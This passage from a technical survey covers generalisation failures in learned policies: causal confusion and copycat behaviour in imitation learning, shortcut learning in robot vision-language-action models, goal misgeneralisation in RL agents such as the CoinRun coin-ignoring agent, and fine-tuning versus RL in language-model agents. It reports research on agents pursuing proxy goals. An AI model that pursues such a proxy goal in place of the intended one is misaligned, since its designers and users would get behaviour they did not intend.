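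The most effective remedy was to use a running average of the weights as the policy. A simplified model from the paper shows why. A single parameter θ has an ideal value μ, the training loss is ½(θ − μ)², and the reward collapses when θ is too far from μ. With a step size of 0.1 and gradient noise of standard deviation 1, θ fluctuates around μ with a standard deviation of about 0.23. If the reward collapses at a distance of 0.1, the policy is bad after about two-thirds of the updates. A running average that moves 0.1% of the way towards the latest θ at each update has a standard deviation of about 0.02, so it gives a bad policy less than once in 100,000 updates.

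Averaging greatly reduced the swings on the walking task and never hurt performance in the other experiments, although some tasks, such as controlling a simulated humanoid, had milder swings to begin with. Averaging cannot replace missing data, so in the swap system an averaged clone would still do nothing at e₂.

### Copying the wrong cue

A cloned policy may also fail because of causal confusion, which means relying on an input that accompanies the expert's actions without causing them. de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, describe a car whose dashboard has a light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. A policy that sees the dashboard can predict the driver's braking from the light and ignore pedestrians. It does well on recordings of the driver, but when it drives by itself, the light comes on only after it brakes, so the policy never gets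 the signal it relies on to start braking.

The expert's previous action is an especially easy cue for a policy to rely on. Suppose a driver brakes for 20 consecutive steps out of every 100. Repeating the previous action is then right 98% of the time and wrong only when the driver starts or stops braking. But a policy that follows this rule and starts with the brake released will never brake. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this the copycat problem and describes it as a widespread form of causal confusion in policies that receive past observations.

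To measure the effect, de Haan and colleagues added the previous action to the inputs of policies for five standard tasks, including three Atari games. All the policies predicted the expert's actions almost perfectly on recordings held out from training. But the policies given the previous action needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as those without it, or never did. In *Pong*, adding the previous action made the policy better at predicting the expert's actions on held-out recordings but worse at playing the game.

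The same pattern appears in a driving experiment by Wang and colleagues, cited by de Haan and colleagues. A policy that received the car's past positions predicted the expert's actions better than a policy that did not. But when driving, it covered only about 145 units of distance, compared with 269 for the other policy, and had nearly twice as many collisions (6.5 against 3.4). Testing on more of the expert's recordings cannot reveal this problem, because the misleading correlation holds there too.

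De Haan and colleagues searched for the right inputs by training a single network that could act on any subset of them, running it with different subsets, and keeping the subset that earned the most reward. On two control tasks, tens of runs were enough to identify the inputs that mattered. In another version, an expert labelled states where the network's action depended on which subset it used. This version needed far fewer labels than DAgger, which took tens of thousands to reach similar rewards on one task, but it did not work on the Atari games.

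Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, developed a method that varies the system's initial state to detect misleading inputs and hide them from the policy. They prove that, under certain assumptions, the method never hides an input that influences the expert. They applied it to two small simulated systems, so its value for camera images is unclear.

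### Shortcuts in general-purpose robot policies

Large robot policies have similar problems. A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. Engineers typically start with a network trained on internet images and text, then train it on robot demonstrations, mostly by imitation.

In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) examined policies trained on Open X-Embodiment, a collection of more than a million robot recordings from many laboratories. In a simulator, they instructed three such policies to put a spoon on a towel, but all three consistently tried to pick up a can of Coke instead. The two tasks came from different laboratories' datasets, and the appearance of the scene evidently determined which one the policies attempted.

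A simple formula shows how combining datasets creates such shortcuts. Suppose two equally large datasets have no tasks or camera viewpoints in common, and that tasks and viewpoints are independent within each. A standard measure of how well the viewpoint predicts the task, running from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly), is then

4 / (4 + C),

where C is the total variety of tasks and viewpoints within the two datasets, measured in bits. If each dataset has one task and one viewpoint, C is 0 and the measure is 1. If each has four equally common tasks and four equally common viewpoints, C is 8 and the measure falls to 1/3.

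The formula describes only the data. To explain what a network learns from them, Xing and colleagues appeal to the tendency of gradient descent to learn simple, strong patterns first. In Open X-Embodiment, the images differ far more between datasets than the instructions do, so a policy is likely to learn to use the images before it learns to use the instructions.

They tested this on a real robot arm with π₀, a large vision-language-action model. They fine-tuned it on one task filmed from one viewpoint and a second task filmed from another, then tested it with the viewpoints swapped. The shortcut score in the table is a human rating of the extent to which the robot followed the viewpoint, doing the task it was paired with in training, instead of the instruction.

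| Fine-tuning data | Shortcut score | Success with viewpoints swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Two tasks, one viewpoint each | 0.6 | 20% |
| The same, plus a third task from both viewpoints | 0 | 75% |
| The same two tasks, plus synthetic images from the other viewpoint | 0.15 | 55% |

The result for the third task is surprising because the new data did not rule out the shortcut. A policy could still fit every training example by following the instruction for the third task and the viewpoint for the other two. But that rule is more complicated than always following the instruction, and the trained policy did not use it. A simplicity bias may well have favoured the intended behaviour. The synthetic images did show the swapped combinations, though they helped less.

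More variety can also hurt performance. In a simulated experiment, Xing and colleagues increased the number of viewpoints from 2 to 10 but gave each task its own viewpoint. Success on new combinations of task and viewpoint fell to zero because the viewpoint now identified the task exactly.

Research from 2026 suggests that newer models still often make little use of instructions. *LangForce* (2026) compares a model trained on images alone with one that also received instructions. The first had a training loss of 0.13 and the second 0.08, so the instructions improved the fit only a little. The image-only model almost never succeeded in simulated scenes that looked different from its training data. *Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested a real robot on six tasks with the same four objects in front of it. One existing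 model made the same movement whatever the instruction and never succeeded. The paper's own method succeeded 50% of the time with the standard instructions and 40% with rephrased ones. But the existing model failed even with the standard wording, so it had not learned the tasks, which is a different problem from poor generalisation.

*VLA-GAUGE* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest test so far, covering 12 vision-language-action models. The models averaged 32.9% on tasks from familiar distributions and 7.2% on unfamiliar ones. When the unfamiliar tasks required new combinations of skills, nine of the 12 models scored zero. A separate robustness score averaged 16.5 with one kind of disturbance and 2.9 with three kinds at once. The low scores on familiar distributions suggest that unfamiliarity explains only part of the failure.

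Pretraining on internet data seems to protect against some changes more than others. In *Colosseum V2*, Morgan, Oh and colleagues (2026) compared the pretrained model π₀.₅ with ACT, an action-chunking method, on 28 simulated tasks. ACT lost more performance than π₀.₅ when the scene's appearance changed. Changing the instruction, including removing it or substituting one for a different task, had little effect on ACT, which suggests that ACT hardly used the instruction.

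Some models perform well under particular changes. In *Look Before Acting* (2026), a model designed to make better use of visual detail succeeded 90% of the time at the first step of a fruit-picking task against an unfamiliar background, and every time at pouring a drink under new lighting. *Qwen-VLA* (2026) reports success rates of 57.5% and 59.6% on two tests of following directions through unseen environments. Each of these tests covers a narrower range of changes than VLA-GAUGE does.

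Demonstrations collected where a policy fails can improve it substantially. Xiao and colleagues searched for conditions in which π₀.₅ failed, then fine-tuned it on demonstrations collected there. On held-out scenarios, its score on new tasks rose by 72.4 points, and its robustness to a chosen combination of disturbances rose by 31.8. Fine-tuning on a larger set of demonstrations that varied one factor at a time raised robustness by only 10.9. The held-out scenarios tested weaknesses similar to those the new data addressed, so the gains may not carry over to other kinds of change.

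### Does trial and error generalise better?

Song (2025), in *Good Actions Succeed, Bad Actions Generalize*, compared cloning with PPO, a policy-gradient method, on a task where a simulated robot had to use its camera to reach a given point in a building. Both policies had the same recurrent architecture and trained from scratch in four buildings, with 2,000 pairs of starting points and goals in each. The cloned policy learned from the shortest path for each pair, while PPO learned from its own attempts.

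On pairs from training, the cloned policy succeeded about 96% of the time and took shorter paths than PPO. On new pairs in the same buildings, PPO succeeded 96.75% of the time and clearly outperformed the cloned policy. PPO also did better in 14 unseen buildings. When Song gave the cloned policy another 2,000 shortest paths per building, it nearly matched PPO on a score that combines success with path length, but it still reached the goal less often. When the cloned policy succeeded, it almost always took the shortest path, whereas PPO often took a longer one.

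Song attributes PPO's advantage to what it learns from failed attempts. A run that misses its goal still passes through useful places, and PPO's value estimates could let it combine parts of different runs into a new route. A simpler explanation also fits the results. PPO visited many states away from the shortest paths and learned how to continue from them, while the cloned policy had no examples there. Giving the cloned policy expert labels for those states, as DAgger does, would help distinguish between the two explanations. Song also predicts that the gap in success would remain however many shortest paths the cloned policy was trained on, but the existing experiment does not test this.

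Reinforcement learning, which trains a policy by trial and error, does not guarantee better generalisation. SimpleVLA-RL, a vision-language-action model fine-tuned this way, has a reported success rate of 99.1% on LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated robot tasks. But when Xiao and colleagues tested 12 models on new tasks, it scored 8.0%, second to last.

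## When two goals fit the training rewards equally, which one does an agent pursue?

In goal misgeneralisation, a policy stays competent in new conditions but pursues a goal that matched the intended one only during training. This differs from a quadcopter falling or a car with a cloned policy leaving the road, where the controller fails to do anything useful in an unfamiliar state. The unintended goal is called a proxy goal if it earns the same reward as the intended goal in training. Since the rewards can't distinguish the two goals, which one the policy pursues depends on implicit bias.

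### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known example uses CoinRun, a platform game that *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced to test how well agents handle new levels. The character starts at the far left of each level and earns a reward only by reaching a coin at the far right. Along the way it must avoid stationary and moving obstacles, which kill it on contact.

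Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents with PPO on many such levels, where going right and getting the coin always earned the same reward, then moved the coin to a random reachable place. The agents still got past the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

An agent that ignores the coin will still collect it sometimes, because the coin may lie in its path, so collecting the coin is weak evidence that the agent was pursuing it. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, while a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The small difference may only reflect the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava, since it did not seek out the coin and carried on past it.

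When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agents missed it far less often in testing, and random placement in more levels helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) varied the range of positions instead. An agent trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of the level went to coins anywhere in it. The rule "run to the last fifth of the level, then look for the coin" would have fitted this training just as well, but the agent learned the simpler and more useful rule of going to the coin wherever it was.

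It took more variety in training to change the agent's behaviour in a maze, where a mouse had to reach a piece of cheese. If the cheese was always in the upper right corner during training, the mouse later went to that corner wherever the cheese was. Langosco and colleagues then placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner, and enlarged the region step by step. The mouse kept relying on the location until the region was quite large, even though going to the corner no longer always earned the reward.

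In another maze, the agent earned rewards by opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so an agent that collected every key did well. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys drawn in the inventory display. Langosco and colleagues suggest that key collecting was easier to learn partly because an agent picks up keys more often than it earns rewards.

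### Does the agent really have a goal?

People can easily read a goal into any behaviour, so Langosco and colleagues propose a test that compares two explanations of the path a policy takes. The first is that the policy is pursuing some reward function, and the second is that it follows fixed rules with no aim. A policy counts as misgeneralising its goal if it earns little reward in the new conditions and the first explanation predicts its path better than the second.

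In a small grid world, researchers calculated the probability that a goal explained a policy's behaviour. It was 0.9999 for a policy that walked reliably to where the target had been in training, and about 0.07 for one that had memorised a single route and moved at random elsewhere. The calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments, so the claim that the CoinRun agent has a goal rests on less formal observation.

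The CoinRun agent also may not have a single goal. PPO trains a critic, which estimates future reward, alongside the policy, or actor. The critic's estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to them. Langosco and colleagues then let the character pass through the wall at the end. In all 114 cases where the agent reached this wall, it went through and kept moving right, even though the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall. The critic had learned to assign high value to being at the wall, while the actor had learned to move right, and neither had learned to value the coin.

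### How one feature starves another

Langosco and colleagues expect training to favour proxies that use simpler features or that give more frequent signs of success. Such a preference could come from gradient starvation, in which a feature learned early removes the error signal that would have taught the network other features. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) coined the term for cases where the most frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones.

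The mechanism follows from the logistic loss, which gives an example less influence as its score rises. Once an easy feature has raised the score from 0 to 5, the example's influence on the weights is about 75 times weaker than at the start. This reduction applies to every weight, including those for features the network has yet to learn. Those features may be just as informative, but little error remains for them to reduce.

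*Gradient Starvation* (2020) proves a version of this for very wide networks, using the neural tangent kernel approximation. It assumes two classes, a penalty on the size of the weights, and two features of different strengths that overlap slightly across the examples. Under these assumptions, increasing the strength of the stronger feature reduces the trained network's response to the weaker one.

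The paper illustrates the problem with a chess book that marks the best move in each position with a red arrow. A network can fit the whole book by following the arrows. The positions also contain what the network would need to learn chess, but once it follows the arrows, almost no error is left to learn from.

In one experiment, a network had to tell the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. Colour matched the label in 80% to 90% of training images but in only 10% of test images. A quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong, so no rule based on shape could be right more than 75% of the time. A network trained in the ordinary way classified 23.7% of the test images correctly, far worse than guessing, while a network that saw only grey images classified 73.0% correctly.

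The paper's remedy, spectral decoupling, penalises large outputs instead of large weights. A network trained this way reached 68.4% accuracy. It still learned the colour, but less confidently, and it also learned the shapes, so it usually followed the shapes when the two conflicted. However, the penalty's strength was tuned on the test condition, which a designer could not do without knowing which correlation would break.

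Gradient starvation can also be useful when the strongest features remain reliable in new conditions, because a network that never learns the weaker features has less opportunity to overfit.

Policy gradient can have a similar effect without a logistic loss. In the two-dimensional LQR system, the controller's response at e₂ stopped improving once it handled e₁. In CoinRun, an agent that always reaches the right end always gets the coin, so ignoring the coin never lowers its training reward. This plausibly explains the result, but the CoinRun experiments did not test it directly.

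### A coin task with two numbers

A linear example shows how the choice between goals can depend on the encoding, though it leaves out almost everything about the game. Suppose the policy receives two numbers. The first is always a, and the second is b when the coin is to the right and −b when it is to the left, with a and b both positive. The policy goes right if a weighted sum of the two numbers is positive. A positive weight on the first number alone gives "always go right", and a positive weight on the second alone gives "go to the coin". We train the policy with the logistic loss to copy the best move.

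If the coin is always to the right in training, every input is (a, b), and every update is a multiple of (a, b). The weights grow without limit, so they end up pointing along (a, b) from any starting point, which is the maximum-margin direction here. When the coin is to the left, the total is then a positive multiple of

(a, b) · (a, −b) = a² − b².

The agent therefore still goes right exactly when a exceeds b. With a = 1 and b = 0.5, it moves away from the coin. If a designer rescales the second number so that b = 2, the same training gives an agent that goes to the coin. Both versions contain the same information and reward the same moves, so the difference in behaviour comes only from the encoding.

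Starvation appears in this example too, because the coin contributes less when the constant signal is stronger. Suppose training starts from zero weights and stops when the total on the training input reaches 5. The coin's contribution to that total is 5b²/(a² + b²). With b = 0.5, this is 1 when a = 1 but about 0.3 when a = 2.

Now suppose the coin is to the left in a share s of the training examples, where the correct move is left. The policy can no longer fit the data by always going right. For any share above zero, the weights eventually point along (0, 1), which is the correct rule. But training may take a long time to get there. After one step from zero, the weights are proportional to ((1 − 2s)a, b), so the agent still goes right with the coin on the left if

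(1 − 2s)a² > b².

With a = 1, b = 0.5 and s = 0.05, the left side is 0.9 and the right side is 0.25, so the agent goes the wrong way.

More training at first makes the agent more likely to go the wrong way. With a step size of 1, its probability of going right when the coin is on the left rises to about 76% after 16 steps and stays above one half until nearly 90 steps. Throughout this time, its preferred move is correct in 95% of the training examples. A designer who accepted 95% and stopped after 50 steps would have an agent that always prefers to go right. The training data included the 5% of examples that distinguish the goals, but 50 steps were too few for them to change the agent's preferred move.

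In September 2026, Levine posed an open problem about how far this carries over to neural networks, using a one-dimensional version of CoinRun. A two-layer network learns to imitate optimal play by gradient descent on the logistic loss, with the coin at a random position in some share of the training episodes. The problem is to find the probability, over the random starting weights, that the trained network follows the proxy in a state where the two goals conflict. The answer should depend on the share of episodes with a randomly placed coin, the width of the network and the encoding of the inputs.

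For linear policies the starting weights do not matter, as in the example above. The standard infinite-width limits behave the same way if certain assumptions about convergence hold. For networks of finite width, Levine lists the problem as open for every share of random coins, including zero, and even with only two hidden units. One reason to expect a different answer is that, unlike in a linear policy, the random starting weights determine which states activate each ReLU unit, and so which states it learns from.

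### Colour, shape and the random seed

Experiments with larger networks suggest that both the encoding and the starting point can affect which goal an agent pursues. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem 89% of the time, apparently favouring colour over shape.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 1,000 agents in a simplified maze to find out why. An agent receives each image as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue. Pure yellow is full red and full green with no blue, so an agent can find a yellow line using either the red or the green grid alone. A red line on a black background does not appear in the green grid, so an agent that relies on that grid goes to the yellow gem because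 it is the only object visible in it.

To test this explanation, researchers trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line on a black background, then offered each a choice between a red line and a green line. The agents split roughly evenly, although many had no strong preference. The strength of an agent's preference for green over red accounted for 56% of the variation in how often it chose the yellow gem over the red line. Much of the apparent preference for colour over shape therefore came from an arbitrary choice between two grids, although a few agents did seem to respond to the shape.

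These agents differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the training levels. A linear policy that started from zero would give two equally informative grids equal weight, but many of these networks came to rely mainly on one grid. Of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still navigating well. A researcher who observes the preference of a single trained agent may therefore learn very little about the training method.

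### Goals left over from earlier training

Many systems are trained in several stages with different objectives, so the last stage starts from weights that an earlier goal has shaped. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied how this history affects what an agent pursues in new conditions.

Brown and Young used PPO to train 298 agents to move through randomly generated mazes and reach an object with a certain colour and shape, such as a red cross. Some agents trained on one goal and others on two in succession, with three million steps for each stage. Some mazes also contained a distractor, an object that had no effect on the reward. Brown and Young then placed each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first. They used every pair from a set of 24 objects, which gives 276 test environments, and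 ran 100 episodes in each. The objects included a colour and two shapes that had never been part of a goal in training.

Training did not require the agents to have consistent preferences between such objects. Brown and Young tested whether they did by scoring each object for each agent with the Elo system, which is used to rate chess players. The difference between two objects' scores predicts how often the agent will choose one over the other. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the favoured object in 89.7% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties. The agents' preferences were therefore mostly coherent, in that a single ranking described them well.

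What the agents preferred depended on the features and on their training history. Among the 108 agents that trained without distractors, shape usually mattered more than colour, the opposite of what Langosco and colleagues had found with the yellow gem. The cross had the strongest effect of any feature, and black, which was also the colour of the maze walls, had the weakest.

Early goals also persisted. An agent that trained first on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly favoured blue objects and diamonds, although the second stage never rewarded it for reaching either.

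When the two goals shared a feature, the first training stage affected what the agent learned in the second. An agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross came to value red more strongly, but it valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross. The agent trained only on the cross had to learn to recognise its goal, while the other already responded to red objects and had less left to learn. Brown and Young note that this resembles gradient starvation, with the first training stage supplying the dominant feature.

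### Predicting preferences from the training history

Brown and Young built a small model of these effects, which they call latent policy gradients. It replaces the agent's network, which has 4.8 million parameters, with ten numbers, w, that change during a simulated training run. Each object has a list φ of ones and zeros that marks its colour and shape. The value of the object to the agent is

v = φ · S w,

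where the matrix S determines how quickly agents learn to value each feature and how much they confuse one feature with another. The simulated agent reaches a lone object with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ᵛ).

Training in the model follows the gradient of this probability for the goal object, plus τ times an entropy term that favours some randomness. Without distractors, the gradient always points along Sᵀφ, and it vanishes when the goal's value reaches 1/τ. If a stage of training runs until then, it changes w to

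w + [(1/τ − φ · S w) / ‖Sᵀφ‖²] Sᵀφ.

The numerator is how far the goal's value falls short of 1/τ. The formula projects w onto the set of points where the goal has the value 1/τ, so it makes the smallest change to w that gives the goal this value. Gradient descent in linear regression also makes the smallest sufficient change when it ends at the perfect fit closest to its starting weights.

A simplified case shows why this reproduces the findings. Suppose S is the identity matrix, all the weights start at zero, and the target value 1/τ is 2. Training on a red diamond gives red and diamond a weight of 1 each. A red cross then already has a value of 1 because it is red. The second stage has to add only 1 more, which it splits equally between red and cross.

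| Training history | Red | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

In the second row, the diamond keeps its weight, red gains weight, and the cross gets only half the weight it has in the first row. Reversing the order swaps the weights of the two shapes. If the first goal had been a blue diamond, which shares nothing with a red cross, all four features would end at 1 in either order. This also agrees with the experiments, where order mattered strongly only when the goals shared a feature.

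In the fitted model, features differ in strength. If the weights start at zero, an agent trained on a red cross values a blue cross about 63% as much as the red cross, and a red diamond only about 29% as much. The model therefore predicts that the agent would go to the blue cross rather than the red diamond.

Brown and Young measured how far the model's predicted choices were from the agents' actual choices. They compared the model with a version that ignores the order of the stages and one that considers only the last stage. Lower numbers in the table are better.

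| Model | Error when fitted to all agents | Error on two-stage agents when fitted only to single-stage ones |
|---|---|---|
| Latent policy gradients | 0.151 | 0.185 |
| Order of stages ignored | 0.153 | 0.202 |
| Last stage only | 0.204 | 0.264 |
| Equal probability for every outcome | 0.368 | 0.378 |

The model predicts far better than chance, even for agents with a kind of training history it was not fitted to. The last-stage version predicts poorly, which confirms that earlier goals matter. The evidence that their order matters is weaker, because the order-blind version does almost as well as the model when both are fitted to all the agents. It falls further behind when predicting two-stage agents from single-stage ones. Brown and Young conclude that order effects are real but explain only a small part of the variation, and that their model may not yet fully describe these effects.

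More seriously, they trained each agent with only one random seed. Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that the seed alone can reverse an agent's preference, so the results for individual agents, such as the one that trained on the blue diamond first, could be partly due to chance. The averages over many training histories are more reliable, since a chance preference in one agent has little effect on them. All the agents also used the same convolutional network, the same algorithm and the same kind of maze, with at most two stages of training, so the preference for shape over colour may well be specific to this setting.

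### Training on the levels that separate the goals

Designers would have less need to predict which goal an agent will pursue if training could distinguish the goals. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random during training does this, and the designer knows to do it because the coin's position is a known problem. In a more complicated environment, designers may not know what the proxy is or which levels would expose it.

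*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to find those levels automatically. An agent's regret in a level is the best reward possible there minus the reward the agent gets. Suppose a mouse always runs to the corner of a maze, and the cheese is usually there. The mouse's regret is low in most levels but high in the few where the cheese is elsewhere. An algorithm that keeps choosing levels with high regret will choose those few, even though it has no description of the proxy goal of reaching the corner.

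They first show why ordinary training can fail. Ordinary training maximises the average reward over a fixed mix of levels, but in practice it stops short of the maximum. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1 and the goals conflict in only 1% of the levels. A policy that pursues the proxy everywhere then loses at most 0.01 on average, so training that stops within 0.01 of the maximum could produce it. After deployment, that policy could fail in nearly every level if the goals conflict in most of them. The theorem shows that training can produce such a policy, not that it will. Which of the policies within 0.01 of the maximum it produces would depend on implicit bias, about which the theorem makes no assumption.

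Minimax-regret training aims for the policy whose regret is smallest under the worst possible mix of levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if a policy can observe the whole level and comes within ε of this minimum, its reward is within ε of the best possible on any mix of the same levels. The guarantee covers rare levels because the worst-case mix can consist entirely of them. This removes much of the ambiguity about which goal to pursue, instead of relying on a favourable implicit bias to resolve it.

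The practical methods only approximate this ideal. Prioritised level replay repeatedly draws new levels from the training mix, estimates the agent's regret in each and stores those with the highest estimates for training. ACCEL also makes small random edits to the stored levels, so once it finds a useful level, it can produce many similar ones. Both methods raise the share of levels that separate the goals. In the linear coin example, raising the share of coin-left states from 5% to more than 37.5% would make the agent go the correct way after the first step.

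Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the methods on three maze tasks. The cheese was usually in a corner in the first task and usually on a dish in the second. In the third, the agent had to open chests with keys. They varied how often the goals conflicted during training, from one level in 100,000 to one in ten, and also tried training with no conflicting levels.

Ordinary training needed a share of about 10% to learn the intended goal in the corner and chest tasks, and about 1% in the dish task. In the corner task, all the regret-based methods succeeded at 1%, and some succeeded at lower shares. The strongest combination, ACCEL with exact knowledge of the best possible reward in each level, performed well in all three tasks at every share above zero, including one level in 100,000.

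That exact knowledge came from a program that solved each maze, which a designer would rarely have for a realistic task. Without it, the methods estimated the best possible reward as the highest reward the agent had ever earned in that level. This worked badly in the chest task. The levels that separated the goals had many keys and few chests, so an agent was unlikely to do well in them by chance. The algorithm therefore underestimated the best possible reward, and with it the regret. ACCEL with estimated regret did worse there than ordinary training, apparently because editing levels gave it more freedom to follow the misleading estimates.

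Replay also cannot help if the training mix contains no level that separates the goals, because it can only keep levels it has already drawn. ACCEL can still succeed, but only if its edits can create such levels, for instance by moving the cheese out of the corner. In the main experiments, the edits could not create them.

Even a perfect search would depend on the reward being correct in the unusual levels it finds, which the designer is least likely to have considered when writing the reward function. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that if no level available before deployment separates the goals, other methods may be necessary, such as training an agent to recognise an unfamiliar situation and ask an expert what to do.

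## What does training select in language-model agents?

A language-model agent is a policy that reads and writes text. Its state is all the text so far, including the user's request, and its action is the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Some sequences of tokens call a software tool, such as one that runs programs, and the tool's output becomes part of the next state.

Developers first pretrain the model to predict the next token in a large collection of text. They then train it to reproduce recorded answers in supervised fine-tuning, a form of behaviour cloning. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, and training raises the probability of those that score well.

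The linear controllers discussed earlier kept their initial response of zero in directions that training never reached. A pretrained language model already responds to almost any input before fine-tuning. By analogy, we might expect the fine-tuned model to keep most of its pretrained behaviour where fine-tuning did not require a change. How far this holds depends on the training method.

### Staying close to the starting model

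In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) fine-tuned a three-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and a robot policy on picking up a can. They measured forgetting, the loss of performance on unrelated tasks. Reinforcement learning improved the new skill with almost no forgetting. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar performance on the new task only by losing older abilities, most of all when the new task was mathematics. The reward was 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no penalty for moving away from the original model.

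Their explanation is that reinforcement learning favours solutions close to the starting policy. They measure closeness between the probabilities of answers, not between weights, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(y) log(p(y)/q(y)),

where the sum runs over the possible answers y. Their theorem covers a finite set of answers, a reward of 0 or 1 and a convex family of policies. Under certain regularity conditions, policy gradient converges to the policy π that has the smallest KL(π‖π₀) among all those with full reward, where π₀ is the starting policy.

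Suppose a question has two correct answers. The starting model gives the first with probability 0.4 and the second with probability 0.1, and it is wrong the rest of the time. Any split between the correct answers earns full reward, but the split closest to the starting model is 0.8 and 0.2, with a KL divergence of 0.69. If a fine-tuning dataset always contains the second answer, supervised training pushes that answer's probability towards 1, where the divergence is 2.3.

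The theorem models training as an alternation between two projections, but ordinary policy gradient can behave differently. One example is a softmax policy with one adjustable score per answer, trained with exact gradients and very small steps. Each correct answer's score rises in proportion to its probability, so the likelier correct answer becomes even more likely relative to the other. By the time this policy is right 99% of the time, it gives the first answer about 96% of the time and the second about 3%. It is still much closer to the starting model than a policy that always gives the second answer, but the ratio between the two answers has changed. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* also illustrates such "rich-get-richer" dynamics with a simple model.

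Shenfeld and colleagues tested their explanation on a small image network that classified digits as odd or even, where any digit of the right parity counted as correct. They had pretrained the network on digits and clothing, so they could measure how much it forgot about clothing. Forgetting followed the same curve against KL(π₀‖π), measured on the new task, whichever training method they used. The curve explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, while measures of how far the weights had moved explained 34% to 58%. In the language models, the same divergence explained 71%.

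Supervised fine-tuning forgot less than reinforcement learning when its labels came from the distribution of correct answers closest to the starting model. It matched reinforcement learning when its labels came from a network trained by reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning's advantage therefore depends on which answers the model learns from. Penalties for wrong answers do not explain it, because a version that used only correct answers did about as well.

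The theorem doesn't fully explain this pattern, because it concerns the divergence in the opposite direction, KL(π‖π₀), which predicted forgetting slightly less well than KL(π₀‖π). KL(π₀‖π) is infinite for any policy that never makes the starting model's mistakes. Shenfeld and colleagues also don't explain why a larger divergence on the new task should damage old skills, and they tested only models of moderate size.

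### Does reinforcement learning generalise better than fine-tuning?

Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, tested whether a model could apply a new skill when the rules changed, which is different from keeping old skills. They compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, starting both from the same model, which had already had some supervised fine-tuning. In a card game, the model had to combine four cards into a formula equal to 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in testing. In a navigation task, the model chose compass directions in training and turns such as "left" or "slightly right" in testing. Other tests changed the colour of the cards or the city where the model navigated.

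| Test | Before | After reinforcement learning | After more supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards as text, new values | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| Cards as images, new values | 11.2% | 14.2% | 5.6% |
| Navigation as text, new directions | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
| Navigation with images, new directions | 35.7% | 45.0% | 2.5% |
| Cards as images, new colour | 23.6% | 41.2% | 13.7% |
| Navigation with images, new cities | 16.7% | 77.8% | 11.1% |

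With new card values, reinforcement learning gained only about three points, so most of the difference between it and supervised fine-tuning came from the damage fine-tuning did. Reinforcement learning also let the model revise its answer after feedback from a checker. With ten attempts, the gain on new card values was about six points, compared with half a point for a single attempt. Reinforcement learning failed when it started from a model without supervised fine-tuning, because the model's rambling answers could not be scored. It also failed to restore performance on new rules after too much supervised fine-tuning.

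*Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (Lin, Sang and colleagues, 2025) traces much of the damage to prompts that never changed in training. The experiments used the same card game and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. If every training prompt calls the moves "up", "down", "left" and "right", a model can fit the data without reading that part of the prompt. This resembles the car that trained only in forward gear, where the simplest rule ignored the input that never changed.

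To check this, Lin and colleagues built a fake version of Sokoban in which the prompt asked for moves as numbers but only the old words worked. After ordinary supervised fine-tuning, one model still succeeded 93% of the time, so it had learned to solve the puzzle without learning to follow the instruction. They then gave the moves new random names in every training example, and in some runs added chain-of-thought, which is written reasoning that leads to the answer. The table shows results for their Qwen model.

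| Training on Sokoban | Training conditions | Moves renamed as letters | Larger grid, two boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed prompts, answers only | 98% | 0% | 19% |
| Varied prompts, answers only | 91% | 92% | 9% |
| Fixed prompts, with reasoning | 100% | 73% | 28% |
| Varied prompts, with reasoning | 100% | 97% | 40% |
| Reinforcement learning | 90% | 76% | 10% |

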